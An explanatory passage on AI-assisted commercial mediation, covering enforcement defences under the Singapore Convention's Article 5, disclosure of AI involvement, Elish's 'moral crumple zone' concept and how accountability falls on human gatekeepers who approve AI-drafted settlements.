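Suppose A and B are based in different countries and later use a mediator to settle a dispute over late deliveries. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a UN treaty in force since 2020, helps parties enforce international commercial settlements in the countries that have joined it. It excludes consumer, family and employment disputes. It wouldn't cover the original supply contract, which didn't settle a dispute.

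Article 5 allows a court to refuse to enforce a mediated settlement if the party resisting it proves one of several grounds, such as that the agreement is void or its terms are too unclear. A contradiction between clause 3 and clause 9 of an AI draft might make the terms too unclear if nobody could tell what the parties had to do. The court may also refuse on public policy grounds.

Two grounds concern the mediator's conduct: a serious breach of the standards that apply to the mediator or the mediation, and a failure to disclose circumstances that raise justifiable doubts about her impartiality or independence. In both cases, the party must also show that it wouldn't have signed otherwise.

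Professional guidance could matter a great deal here, because a court has to decide which standards applied. B could cite the IBA guidelines if the parties had adopted them in their mediation agreement; otherwise, A could argue that they were only advice. Not disclosing that a chatbot had corrected the mediator's spelling would hardly be a serious breach, but hiding that A's parent company had supplied the AI system that wrote the settlement could well raise doubts about her independence.

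B would need evidence that it wouldn't have signed if it had had the missing information. A note from its board on the day of signing, recording that P1 was the only acceptable package on offer, would be stronger evidence than a director's memory two years later. B would also need the withheld packages, which mediation privilege might keep out of court.

Article 5 also provides only a defence against enforcement. It doesn't cancel the settlement everywhere or make A return money that B has already paid.

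The convention might not cover a settlement that an AI system mediated alone. It defines mediation as a process with the help of a "third person or persons" who can't impose a solution. If a court decided that software isn't a person, neither the convention's help with enforcement nor its grounds about mediators would apply.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

Legal responsibility and public blame don't always fall on the same person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a *moral crumple zone* when she takes the blame, as the nearest human, for a failure she had little power to control, which protects the technological system.

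One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable information and made serious errors. She argues that focusing on those errors drew attention away from how automation had left the pilots with less practice and a confusing situation to take over.

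A gatekeeper could end up in the same position. A mediation centre might buy an AI system, set its instructions and give a mediator 200 drafts to approve in a day. If she approved one with a slanted price, the centre could say that a trained professional reviews every proposal, and the supplier could point to its terms of service. Both statements would be true, and only the mediator would be left to blame. If she also had immunity, she would lose her reputation, and the party who signed would still bear the loss.

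Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, seems to take the opposite view. He built an AI "second brain" that organises speeches, transcripts and other material into a searchable database. A Bloomberg column in Mint quotes him as saying, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability."

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Balakrishnan explains who ought to answer for the work, while Elish describes who tends to get the blame. Balakrishnan is also in an unusually good position to accept responsibility, since he built the tool, put much of his own material into it and can switch it off. By contrast, the mediator with 200 drafts didn't choose the system or the workload.

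His principle also applies to the centre's director. She delegated the reviewing to the mediator, so by his reasoning she still has to answer for how she arranged it. For high-risk systems, Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires an organisation to give its human overseers the training and authority to do the job, so just putting someone's name on an approval form wouldn't be enough.

A log that covers only the gatekeeper can also lead an investigator to blame the wrong person. If it shows that she spent 20 seconds on each draft, the investigator will naturally think she was careless, but the centre's staffing records might show that she had only 20 seconds for each one.
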